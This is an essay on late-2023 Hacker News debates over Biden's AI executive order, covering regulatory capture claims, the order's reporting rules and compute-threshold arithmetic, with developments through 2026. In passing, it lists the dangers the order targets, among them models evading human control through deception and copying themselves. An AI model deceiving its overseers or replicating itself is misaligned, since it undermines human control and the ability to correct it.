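# Hacker News on the Biden AI executive order and the Bletchley summit, late 2023

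## The order, the summit and the Hacker News threads

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI. Programmers and company founders argued about that week's events on Hacker News, an American discussion forum. Their surviving comments deal mainly with whether the order would shield large AI companies from small ones, which AI models it would cover, whether a president had the power to issue it, and whether American rules could matter if other countries ignored them.

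### How Hacker News works

Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, which invests in very young technology companies. Paul Graham launched the site in February 2007 under the name Startup News. Users submit links, mostly on computing and entrepreneurship, and discuss each one in comments beneath it; a link and its comments make up a thread. Anyone can read the site, but posting and voting require an account. In *New Hacker News Guideline*, a post against needless negativity, Y Combinator wrote that it wants the site "to help startups and people doing new work". Readers who share that aim have an obvious reason to scrutinize any rule that might cost a small firm more than a large one.

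Votes largely decide which threads people see. The Hacker News FAQ says the basic formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since it was submitted. The exponent is nicknamed "gravity" because it makes stories sink. If it were 2, a four-hour-old story would need four times the points of a two-hour-old story to rank equally. User flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes "overheated discussions" also move stories down. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reported that the site at that time demoted stories with more comments than votes, a pattern that arguments tend to produce. A 2014 Hacker News comment, apparently by a member of the site's staff, denied that the algorithm penalised stories about social issues as such and attributed the effect mostly to user flags and software that looks for coordinated voting. Either way, a thread about a presidential order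 could sink early while many people still wanted to debate it.

Comments in a thread form a tree, with each one replying to the story or to another comment, and the site ranks them by the same formula as stories. Users collect karma, roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes, and they can downvote other people's comments only once they have enough of it. Flagging requires less karma, and Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* put the threshold at 30. Enough flags kill a comment. Moderators review the flags and revoke flagging privileges from users who abuse them.

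The Hacker News guidelines also ask users not to wage "political or ideological battle" on the site. Someone quoted this rule in the first thread on the order, and one comment there advised muting the political side of the debate but admitted that this is hard when the subject is regulation.

A commenter in a later thread described a weakness of the system that matters for everything said about the order. By the time a post reaches the front page, the commenter wrote, its top comments often come from people who saw only the title and reacted to the article they imagined, and those comments set the tone. The commenter was only partly right to add that the site's rules forbid calling such people out. The guidelines bar remarks about whether someone has read an article, but they suggest "The article mentions that" as an acceptable correction. But a correction posted hours later starts without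 votes and sits beneath a comment that many readers have already seen.

### The week of 30 October 2023

The White House published a bullet-point fact sheet about the order on a Monday and released the full text some hours later. The summit opened that Wednesday and lasted two days. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, reported the release of the declaration shortly after noon, New York time, on the first day. Around the time of the summit, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models.

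The Columbia Journalism Review's newsletter called it "a big week for AI regulation—or at least, the idea of it". The qualification was fair, since the declaration bound nobody and the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose its main duties on companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

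### What the order contained

The order runs to just under 20,000 words. In *Chilson Testimony*, Chilson (2024) told a US House committee that only two of the more than nine thousand executive orders in a university collection were longer. Both concerned the military's manual for courts-martial. By his count, the AI order is 88 times as long as the median, which would be about 230 words.

Most of that length is instructions to federal agencies. The order opens with a statement of purpose and eight principles, which cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. A long list of definitions follows, and then the tasks, usually with a deadline. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks and other financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. The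 Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House science office also had 180 days to draw up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material. Other tasks aimed to put AI to use. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, for example, each had to run a pilot project using AI to help find and fix vulnerabilities in government software.

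The small part that reaches private companies is section 4.2, and it depends on a few technical terms.

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. Section 4.2 concerns a narrower class, the "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

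Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations with numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Section 4.2 uses total operations for models and operations per second for the computing clusters that train them.

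Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. The Biden administration defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually done by a dedicated team that acts like an adversary.

With those terms in hand, section 4.2 is fairly short. It invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and directs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that develop potential dual-use foundation models or show an intent to do so. The companies must describe:

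- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protect that work against sophisticated threats;
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet safety objectives.

The red-team tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had 270 days to write it, but Commerce had to start collecting reports within 90. Until the guidance was ready, companies were to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

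The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Commerce was to set the technical conditions under which models and clusters became subject to reporting. Until it did, the duties applied to models and clusters above fixed thresholds. For most models, the threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute.

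The rest of the section concerns foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring these companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. They would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

### Comments on the fact sheet

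Many comments in the first thread respond to the fact sheet, because only it and press reports were available when they were written. Two comments mention that the text of the order was not yet out. Others quote the order's definitions and figures, so the discussion continued after the text was released.

One passage of the fact sheet caused particular confusion. It said that developers of "the most powerful AI systems" would have to share their safety test results with the government, and that this would ensure the systems were safe "before companies make them public". The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) still reprinted the passage on 1 November, two days after the full order came out. A reader could easily take it to describe a licensing scheme, in which a company submits its model and waits for permission. One commenter asked whether the government would forbid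 Meta to release its next Llama model if the model failed a safety test. Another supposed that officials could declare any AI a serious risk and keep it from the public. Someone else asked, more precisely, whether companies needed "approval or just acknowledgement".

Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report, but it sets no standard that a model must meet and gives no official the power to delay a release. Its interim clause does not even require companies to run tests, since it covers only those "that the company has conducted".

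The fact sheet was just as imprecise about NIST. It said NIST would set "rigorous standards" for testing "to ensure safety before public release", but the order directs NIST to write guidelines and best practices, with the aim of promoting "consensus industry standards".

Still, commenters who feared that more would follow could point to parts of the order. It directed Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make weapons. It also directed officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water. "Of course 'these are just recommendations', but we're getting there," a commenter wrote. That would be wrong as a description of section 4.2, but it was a reasonable forecast of where some of the agency work was meant to lead.

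Without the text, people also had to guess what counted as AI. One commenter turned to the AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document, and found a definition of "automated system" so broad that it seemed to include a program that emails subscribers. After the order appeared, another commenter quoted its actual definition of AI and posted a joke program of a few lines that randomly picks pizza or ice cream for dinner. "Oops, I made a regulated artificial intelligence!" the commenter wrote. The definition is wide, but it describes systems that turn what they perceive into models by automated analysis, which the joke program doesn't do. More importantly, meeting the definition creates no duty under section 4.2, which applies to dual-use foundation models and very large clusters. Section 4.2 also doesn't apply to the short scripts one commenter worried about, which call FFmpeg or ImageMagick,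 two common tools for processing video and images.

Commenters also guessed about watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made content. The fact sheet promised guidance on them from the Department of Commerce, and one commenter imagined a mark that recorded the user's name, the time and the place. The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing and possible methods for labelling such content and tracing its origin. One stated purpose was to establish the authenticity of the government's own digital material.

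The fact sheet did not mislead everyone. One commenter, who noted that the order's text was still missing, worked out from the summary alone that every item after the first, or perhaps the second, was a directive to a federal agency, which is close to the order's actual structure. In *On the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi went through the fact sheet first, then revised his notes to reflect what the order actually said. On Hacker News, later commenters checked the claims against the text. One of them, in the next thread, quoted the clause that makes the reporting thresholds temporary and asked why people were "complaining about phantoms".

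### The threads that survive

Readable copies of two threads survive. The first is item 38067314, "Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", from 30 October 2023. A comment in the second thread links to it and gives its comment count as 334.

The second thread, item 38103638, followed a few days later. The copy lacks its title and comment count, but it was apparently about the new US AI Safety Institute. Commenters suggested joke names for a safety agency and quoted the legal powers of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. One wrote that "standards and testing environments don't sound so bad".

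No readable thread has turned up on the Bletchley Declaration, on the AI researcher Andrew Ng's interview about the motives of large technology companies, or on Steven Sinofsky's essay against the order, *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. However, a commenter in the first thread pasted a passage from Ng's interview.

The copy is good evidence of which arguments people made that week, in what words and for what reasons, but it doesn't show how many people agreed. A complete Hacker News page shows the story's points, the submitter's name, the date and the number of comments, and it indents each reply under the comment it answers. The copy has only the text of the comments. Without the points, nobody can tell whether the site demoted the first thread for having more comments than votes. Without names, ten similar complaints might come from ten people or from two, and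 flags may have hidden other comments before anyone made the copy. The order of the text doesn't show who was replying to whom. For example, one passage in the first thread opens with "Yes.", and readers can only guess what question it answers.

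## The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. Several commenters in the first thread thought the order was an example. Between them, they argued that complying with a rule has a fixed cost regardless of a company's size, which established companies can afford and newcomers can't. They added that the established companies had lobbied for the rule, and concluded that safety was a pretext for keeping competitors out.

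One commenter wrote that a testing regime that takes a team of 20 is "easy to meet for incumbents, but impossible for newcomers", and that existing AI companies were using the government to raise that barrier. The same commenter accepted that AI carries real risks, but expected others to exploit them if American companies did not. Another wrote that people doubted the rules had anything to do with public safety, since their effect was to stop rivals and open-source models from catching up. A third posed as a salesman for auditors who would produce enough paperwork to satisfy any bureaucrat "for a reasonable fee".

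### The authorities commenters cited

A commenter pasted a post by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In it, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting to capture the industry. He said researchers who warned of catastrophe were giving ammunition to lobbyists for a ban on open AI research. If the lobbyists succeeded, he predicted, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. LeCun was a leading AI researcher, but his employer had a stake in the matter. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, so limits on open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI.

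Another comment quoted Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023), Ng was arguing against licensing in that interview, calling it a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He favoured "thoughtful regulation". Biden's order did not require AI developers to hold a licence, so the quotation applies better to the licensing that some companies had proposed than to the order.

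A third authority was Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist whose talk on regulatory capture, "2,851 Miles", is named for the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. A commenter in the later thread objected that anyone can pick cases of too much or too little regulation, and that the talk did not address the issues particular to AI.

### Replies in the threads

Some commenters denied that AI had incumbents to protect. One wrote that only the hardware makers had real cash flow from it, and that nobody yet knew what commercial AI would look like. That is a reason to doubt that anyone controlled the market by October 2023, but companies can seek favourable rules before a market settles.

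A more damaging reply was that newcomers already faced an enormous barrier. One commenter noted that Anthropic, the most recent company to join the leading developers, had done so by hiring a critical mass of former OpenAI staff and raising $700 million in a year. A student working alone was not going to build a leading model, with or without regulation. If entry costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the salaries of 20 testers change little. But this reply works only for companies that train leading models from scratch. A small firm that adapts an existing open-weight model needs far less money, and a compliance department could be its largest expense.

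Another commenter thought the economics of capture did not fit the technology industry, which seldom asks for regulation because its money and skills move quickly from one fashion to the next. This commenter saw the order as a political bargain, "long on symbolism and short on real impact", in which Biden got the industry's support and the industry got some goodwill. In the later thread, someone argued that a lack of rules could favour the biggest companies, because without standards that settle who is liable when a model fails, only firms rich enough to absorb a lawsuit would dare to build applications.

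One commenter in the same thread evidently expected capture to come, though their joke that "an agency needs to exist before it can be captured" looks like a defence of the government. The comment begins "Give them a minute" and adds that there had been no time for a single revolving-door hire.

The best reply came from a commenter who wrote that if AI really could wipe out humanity, the government should regulate it like weapons-grade plutonium. The commenter did not believe in the danger, but thought critics should attack that premise because it was the weakest part of the argument. The reasoning is sound, since governments control plutonium strictly, and the fact that a licensed supplier profits from the controls is no argument for abolishing them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took roughly the course the commenter advised when he told a Senate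 forum that predictions of human extinction came with "minimal or no data" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

### What compliance would have cost

The reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) applied only to models above a very high threshold of training compute and to very large computing clusters, and the order did not require a team of 20.

The Department of Commerce later estimated, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), that the number of companies above the thresholds was between zero and 15, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. A team of 20, each working 2,000 hours a year, would work 40,000 hours, eight times the estimate for the whole industry.

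Commerce's estimate may be too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said that it "vastly underestimates" the work. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees. In its comments, CCIA (2024), the association also asked the department to collect reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and to allow 60 days instead of 30 for follow-up questions. Companies that wanted the reporting duty to keep out competitors would have had little reason to ask for a lighter one.

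So the first two steps of the capture argument hold in general but not for this order. Reporting did have a fixed cost, but newcomers who could not afford it were not required to report. The critics had a better case that broader rules might follow. Commerce could have lowered the thresholds, which were provisional. The order also brought terms such as "model weights" and "dual-use foundation model" into federal policy, which made later rules easier to write. One commenter called the reporting clause "a slippery slope for requiring approval for any AI model". Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months, too soon to tell whether that would have happened.

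The claim that incumbents lobbied for the rules is partly true. Le's *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, a law-journal article critical of the order, describes a White House meeting in May 2023 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the administration. Start-ups had no comparable access. But Meta was one of the seven, which complicates LeCun's division of the industry into companies that lobbied and companies harmed by the lobbying. The companies also did not get everything they had asked for. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had supported licensing by an independent government body, according to the Press Herald. Altman said he favoured regulating established companies with powerful models but warned governments not to damage competition.

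### Sinofsky, the open letter and the case that the order helped openness

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, made the capture charge at greater length in his newsletter, Hardcore Software. He asked readers to imagine that the government had limited the size of databases in the 1970s, with IBM helping to write the limits. He had "no idea" where the order's compute thresholds came from, but guessed that incumbents had supplied numbers that would not disturb their own plans. He also counted 29 senior officials with a part in AI policy under the order, and wrote that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments.

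The guess about the thresholds fits poorly with their effect. According to Commerce, they exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so they spared both small and large developers, and the companies with the most computing power would be the first to cross them. The argument about the 29 officials is also weak. They sat on a council that coordinated the agencies' work, and a company with a reportable model would have sent its reports to Commerce. Sinofsky's argument about access was stronger. Agencies had dozens of reports and guidelines to write, and companies that already had contacts and contracts in Washington would find it easier to influence that work.

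On 3 November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz and a group of founders and researchers sent Biden an open letter. Its signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), an account by one of the signatories, summarises the letter's main arguments that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI and that open models are safer because outsiders can find their flaws. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, complained similarly to the press about "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

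Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, three researchers who also wanted AI to stay open, reached nearly the opposite verdict. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they judged the order good news for openness on balance. They sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups and looked for each in the order. They considered licensing and liability the most dangerous to open models, and the order imposed neither. A developer cannot control what people do with downloaded weights, so serious liability for misuse would amount to a ban on releasing them. Every open model then in existence fell well below the order's reporting threshold. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition in AI and started a pilot programme to give academic researchers computing resources.

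Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that the register of large models could become a stepping stone to licensing, and that developers might keep models just under the threshold to avoid the paperwork. They differed from the letter's signatories mostly in how much weight they gave the order's text relative to a forecast of later extension. Campaigners against technology monopolies were also fairly relaxed about the text. In December 2023, a group of them welcomed the order in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), but warned that big companies could use AI to entrench their dominance.

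The order's treatment of open models soon provided a partial test of the charge. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" and gave its approach to open-source software as an example. That approach consisted of a consultation and a report, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, published in July 2024. The NTIA sided with the signatories on the issue that most worried them. It found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it kept the option of doing so for future models.

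### Whether the warnings were sincere

Commenters often conflated the claim that incumbents would gain from regulation with the claim that incumbents did not believe their own warnings. Neither implies the other. Someone can profit from a sincere warning, and a danger that a company invented could later turn out to be real.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, tried to infer motives from the signatures on a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, he counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft, two junior employees from Meta and none from Apple or Amazon. On what he called an "ultra-cynical" reading, the companies ahead in AI were the ones raising the alarm. But Google supplied the most names, and Thompson thought it was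 slow to release products. He explained this by saying caution suited a company in Google's position. If being ahead and being slow to release products are both motives for raising the alarm, the count is little help in judging whether the signatories were sincere.

The theory that big technology companies used fear of extinction to lobby does not fit well with what most leaders of the richest ones said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was an exception. He replied to Ng that giant computing clusters were the risk,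 "not some startup in a garage".

The warnings came mainly from people who run specialist AI companies, but some had given them before they had a business to protect. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. The charge of inventing the fear is therefore implausible for at least some of the accused, though commercial interest may still have affected what they said. As OpenAI grew, Altman began to play down the risk of extinction, and his September 2024 blog post about the future of AI did not mention it. That shift fits a company trying to avoid regulation better than one trying to bring it about.

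### The companies' lobbying from 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 soon gave the large developers a chance to support a binding rule. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. So did Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which told the bill's author that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. Two of the three companies LeCun had accused, Google and OpenAI, had thus opposed the bill alongside his own employer, Meta, though a company might welcome a mild federal rule and still fight a strict state one.

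The next fight divided them differently. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved strikingly good at finding software flaws, the White House circulated a draft executive order on frontier models. It asked developers to voluntarily submit certain models for government review at least 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft and that OpenAI had supported it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also gave Zuckerberg and Sacks a key role. These positions fit the capture theory better than the fight over SB 1047 does, because OpenAI, which sells closed models, backed government review, and Meta, which is known for open ones, resisted it. But Meta was an incumbent rather than a newcomer, and it succeeded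 in stopping the order.

### The June 2026 order and its thread

Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. A clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Sacks had pushed for that clause and secured the shorter period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

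The capture argument reappeared almost unchanged in the Hacker News thread on the order (item 48372628). One commenter asked whether this was "the door-shutting Altman et al have been pushing for". Another expected the government to complain that open-source and Chinese developers were releasing models without approval, and then to prohibit them. A more favourable commenter called the order a fairly reasonable response to Mythos and thought it would let leading companies coordinate releases without breaking antitrust law. The same commenter added that it "makes a bigger moat for incumbents".

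The fixed-cost argument is even weaker here than it was in 2023, since a company that does not volunteer has no obligations. Being chosen as a trusted partner is a more plausible source of advantage. Lawfare contributors discussing the draft in May warned that it gave officials "a lever to pick winners and losers" and that a voluntary scheme could become the template for a mandatory one, but they still thought the drawbacks were worth accepting. Ng returned to the subject in The Batch's *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, where he introduced the White House's new guidance for frontier developers by recalling years of "intense efforts" to obtain laws for regulatory capture or to suppress open source.

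Some commenters in the 2026 thread worried instead that the government would capture the companies. One thought the review would give the Trump administration leverage to make them spread propaganda or conduct surveillance. The government soon did restrict the leading developers, in ways that did not protect them from competition. Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote in late June that Anthropic could offer its latest models only to a list of about 100 American companies and agencies, and that OpenAI's newest models faced the same restrictions. He described officials banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency".

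By July the argument had moved to Chinese open-weight models, which the White House was considering restricting. Nvidia published a letter defending open models, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Palantir had signed it and Anthropic had not. The State of AI also listed Andreessen Horowitz, Mistral, Replit and Y Combinator as signatories, and reported that Google and OpenAI had not signed. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), however, named OpenAI as one of the companies behind the letter. Several of the start-ups and investors who had accused big technology companies of capture in 2023 were now petitioning the government alongside Microsoft and Nvidia.

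## The reporting threshold and the arithmetic of training compute

Whether a small company had anything to report depended on a few very large numbers. Under section 4.2(b), until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations;
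- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

The Biden administration counted integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, the same as floating-point ones. It also did not adjust for precision, although chips work much faster with short numbers than long ones.

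A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

### A regulated model in 292 days

One commenter in the first thread thought the requirement was "not that high". To show this, the commenter divided 10<sup>23</sup> operations by 3,958 trillion operations per second, the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, and got 292 days "until you have a regulated model".

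The division is correct, but 10<sup>23</sup> is the threshold for biological models. For any other model the threshold is a thousand times higher, and the same chip would take 800 years to reach it.

Even that is too optimistic, because Nvidia's figure of 3,958 trillion is for 8-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half of the values because they are zero. Without sparsity the peak is half as high, and it halves again, to about 989 trillion, with the 16-bit numbers that most developers then used for training. Chips in a large cluster also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40% of the 16-bit peak, each performs about 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The table uses that speed and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which was low for 2023.

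| Training compute | Time on one H100 | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 7.9 years | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 790 years | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 7,900 years | 69 million | $140 million |

A company with 10,000 H100s would therefore need 289 days to reach the general threshold. The $140 million covers one successful training run, but not staff, data or failed experiments.

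The commenter's mistake draws attention to the one threshold that a small organization could cross. A university laboratory or a start-up might be able to spend $140,000 on a protein model, and in 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that had taken about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The argument that reporting has a fixed cost fails for general-purpose models but has some merit for protein models.

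The same commenter asked whether training a convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognize images, "on an endless loop" would trigger the reporting duty. In principle it would, but reaching the threshold would take about 7,900 years on one H100. The commenter was worried by the order's phrase about companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model, but it refers to potential dual-use foundation models, and training a small network endlessly is no evidence that a company intends to develop one.

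### GPT-4 and the speed of new chips

A commenter in the later thread thought that "something like GPT4" probably fell under the reporting rules. OpenAI has never published the model's training compute. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the total would be about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, has a similar estimate. If these estimates are right, GPT-4 used about a fifth of the threshold. This fits Commerce's later statement that the thresholds were above virtually every model in use.

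The commenter then made a better point, writing that graphics chips had become a thousand times faster in ten years and asking what would happen in two years, or five. A thousandfold gain in a decade means speed doubles every year. If the cost of computing fell as quickly, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall from $140 million to $35 million after two years, $4 million after five and $140,000 after ten. A fixed threshold would then cover well-funded start-ups within five years and some individuals within ten.

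There are reasons to expect slower progress. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, also spoke in 2023 of a thousandfold gain over a decade, but he attributed a factor of 16 to simpler ways of representing numbers and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Chips that already calculate with 8-bit numbers can't shorten them many more times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the original rate of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chip progress, which gives an 11-fold improvement in seven years. That is about 31-fold in a decade, after which the training run would still cost $4.5 million.

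The order told Commerce to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly, as needed. Commerce first used this power in its proposed rule of September 2024, which kept the figure of 10<sup>26</sup>, raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and specified that owners should calculate capacity without sparsity. The order had been ambiguous about sparsity. A cluster needs about 25,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on Nvidia's highest figure, which assumes sparsity, and about 50,000 without it. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

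The updating clause answers the claim that the threshold would inevitably reach hobbyists, though not the fear that officials would lower it.

### Regulating uses instead of training

The commenter who raised GPT-4 accepted that regulation was necessary but wanted the government to "regulate applications of AI, not fundamental research in it". Others in the first thread suggested ways to do this. One proposed laws against automating insurance claims and life-and-death decisions. Another would allow the automation but make companies compensate people harmed by its mistakes. A third was less interested in testing a model with questions about nuclear weapons than in checking whether it suggested different rents to members of different protected classes.

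These proposals deal with harms that a compute threshold does not cover. A bank can discriminate with a model that took a few seconds to train. The proposals also put the duty on the organization that makes the decision, which knows what the model is for.

They work less well for the dangers named in section 4.2. Someone using a model to design a weapon won't register an application. If a thief steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the government may have no company to regulate where the model is used. The term "fundamental research" also fits poorly with a training run that costs $140 million, although the order did require companies to report such runs before any product existed.

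Narayanan and colleagues favoured a third approach, which they called defending attack surfaces. The government would protect the things criminals might attack instead of trying to keep capable models away from criminals. They pointed out that the order already did much of this, for example in its measures on synthetic DNA and government software. Their argument about biology is persuasive because anyone making a biological weapon needs physical materials, which may be easier to control than software. But the government can't learn from screening DNA orders which models make the screening more urgent, and the reporting rule was meant to supply that kind of information.

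### Whether compute measures danger

The commenters mostly feared that the threshold would catch too many models. Researchers worried more about the dangerous models it would miss.

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it fairly easily. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter to select models that deserve closer examination, not as a precise measure of risk.

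In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and extra computation when a model answers a question can all improve performance without a matching increase in training compute. She argued that thresholds fixed in advance were likely to fail, and that governments should at least adjust them as models changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

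Narayanan and colleagues also doubted that officials could use a compute threshold, "or any other predetermined criterion", to predict how risky an individual model would be. Their clearest example was fine-tuning, because once a developer releases a model's weights, someone else can change its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, and the new version would not appear in the government's register. They still thought the reports might help officials understand the overall risks.

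These positions are closer than they look. If crossing the threshold only means filing a report, a false alarm wastes a few hundred hours of work, and a rough filter is good enough. Missing a model is more serious, because the government doesn't learn that it exists. The disagreement therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute.

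### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Developers had for years been quickly learning to train models with less compute. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, matching the performance of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than training the original had.

Language models are harder to compare because people stop using old tests once the models have mastered them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

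*C = k* log *F + b*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with more compute, and *b* represents the quality of its training methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models in each family shared a training recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same, log *F* must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. With natural logarithms, that means the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

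If this rate held for three years after the order appeared, a developer could then match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using 216 times less compute, or about 4.6×10<sup>23</sup> operations. At the prices in the table, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $640,000, even without faster chips.

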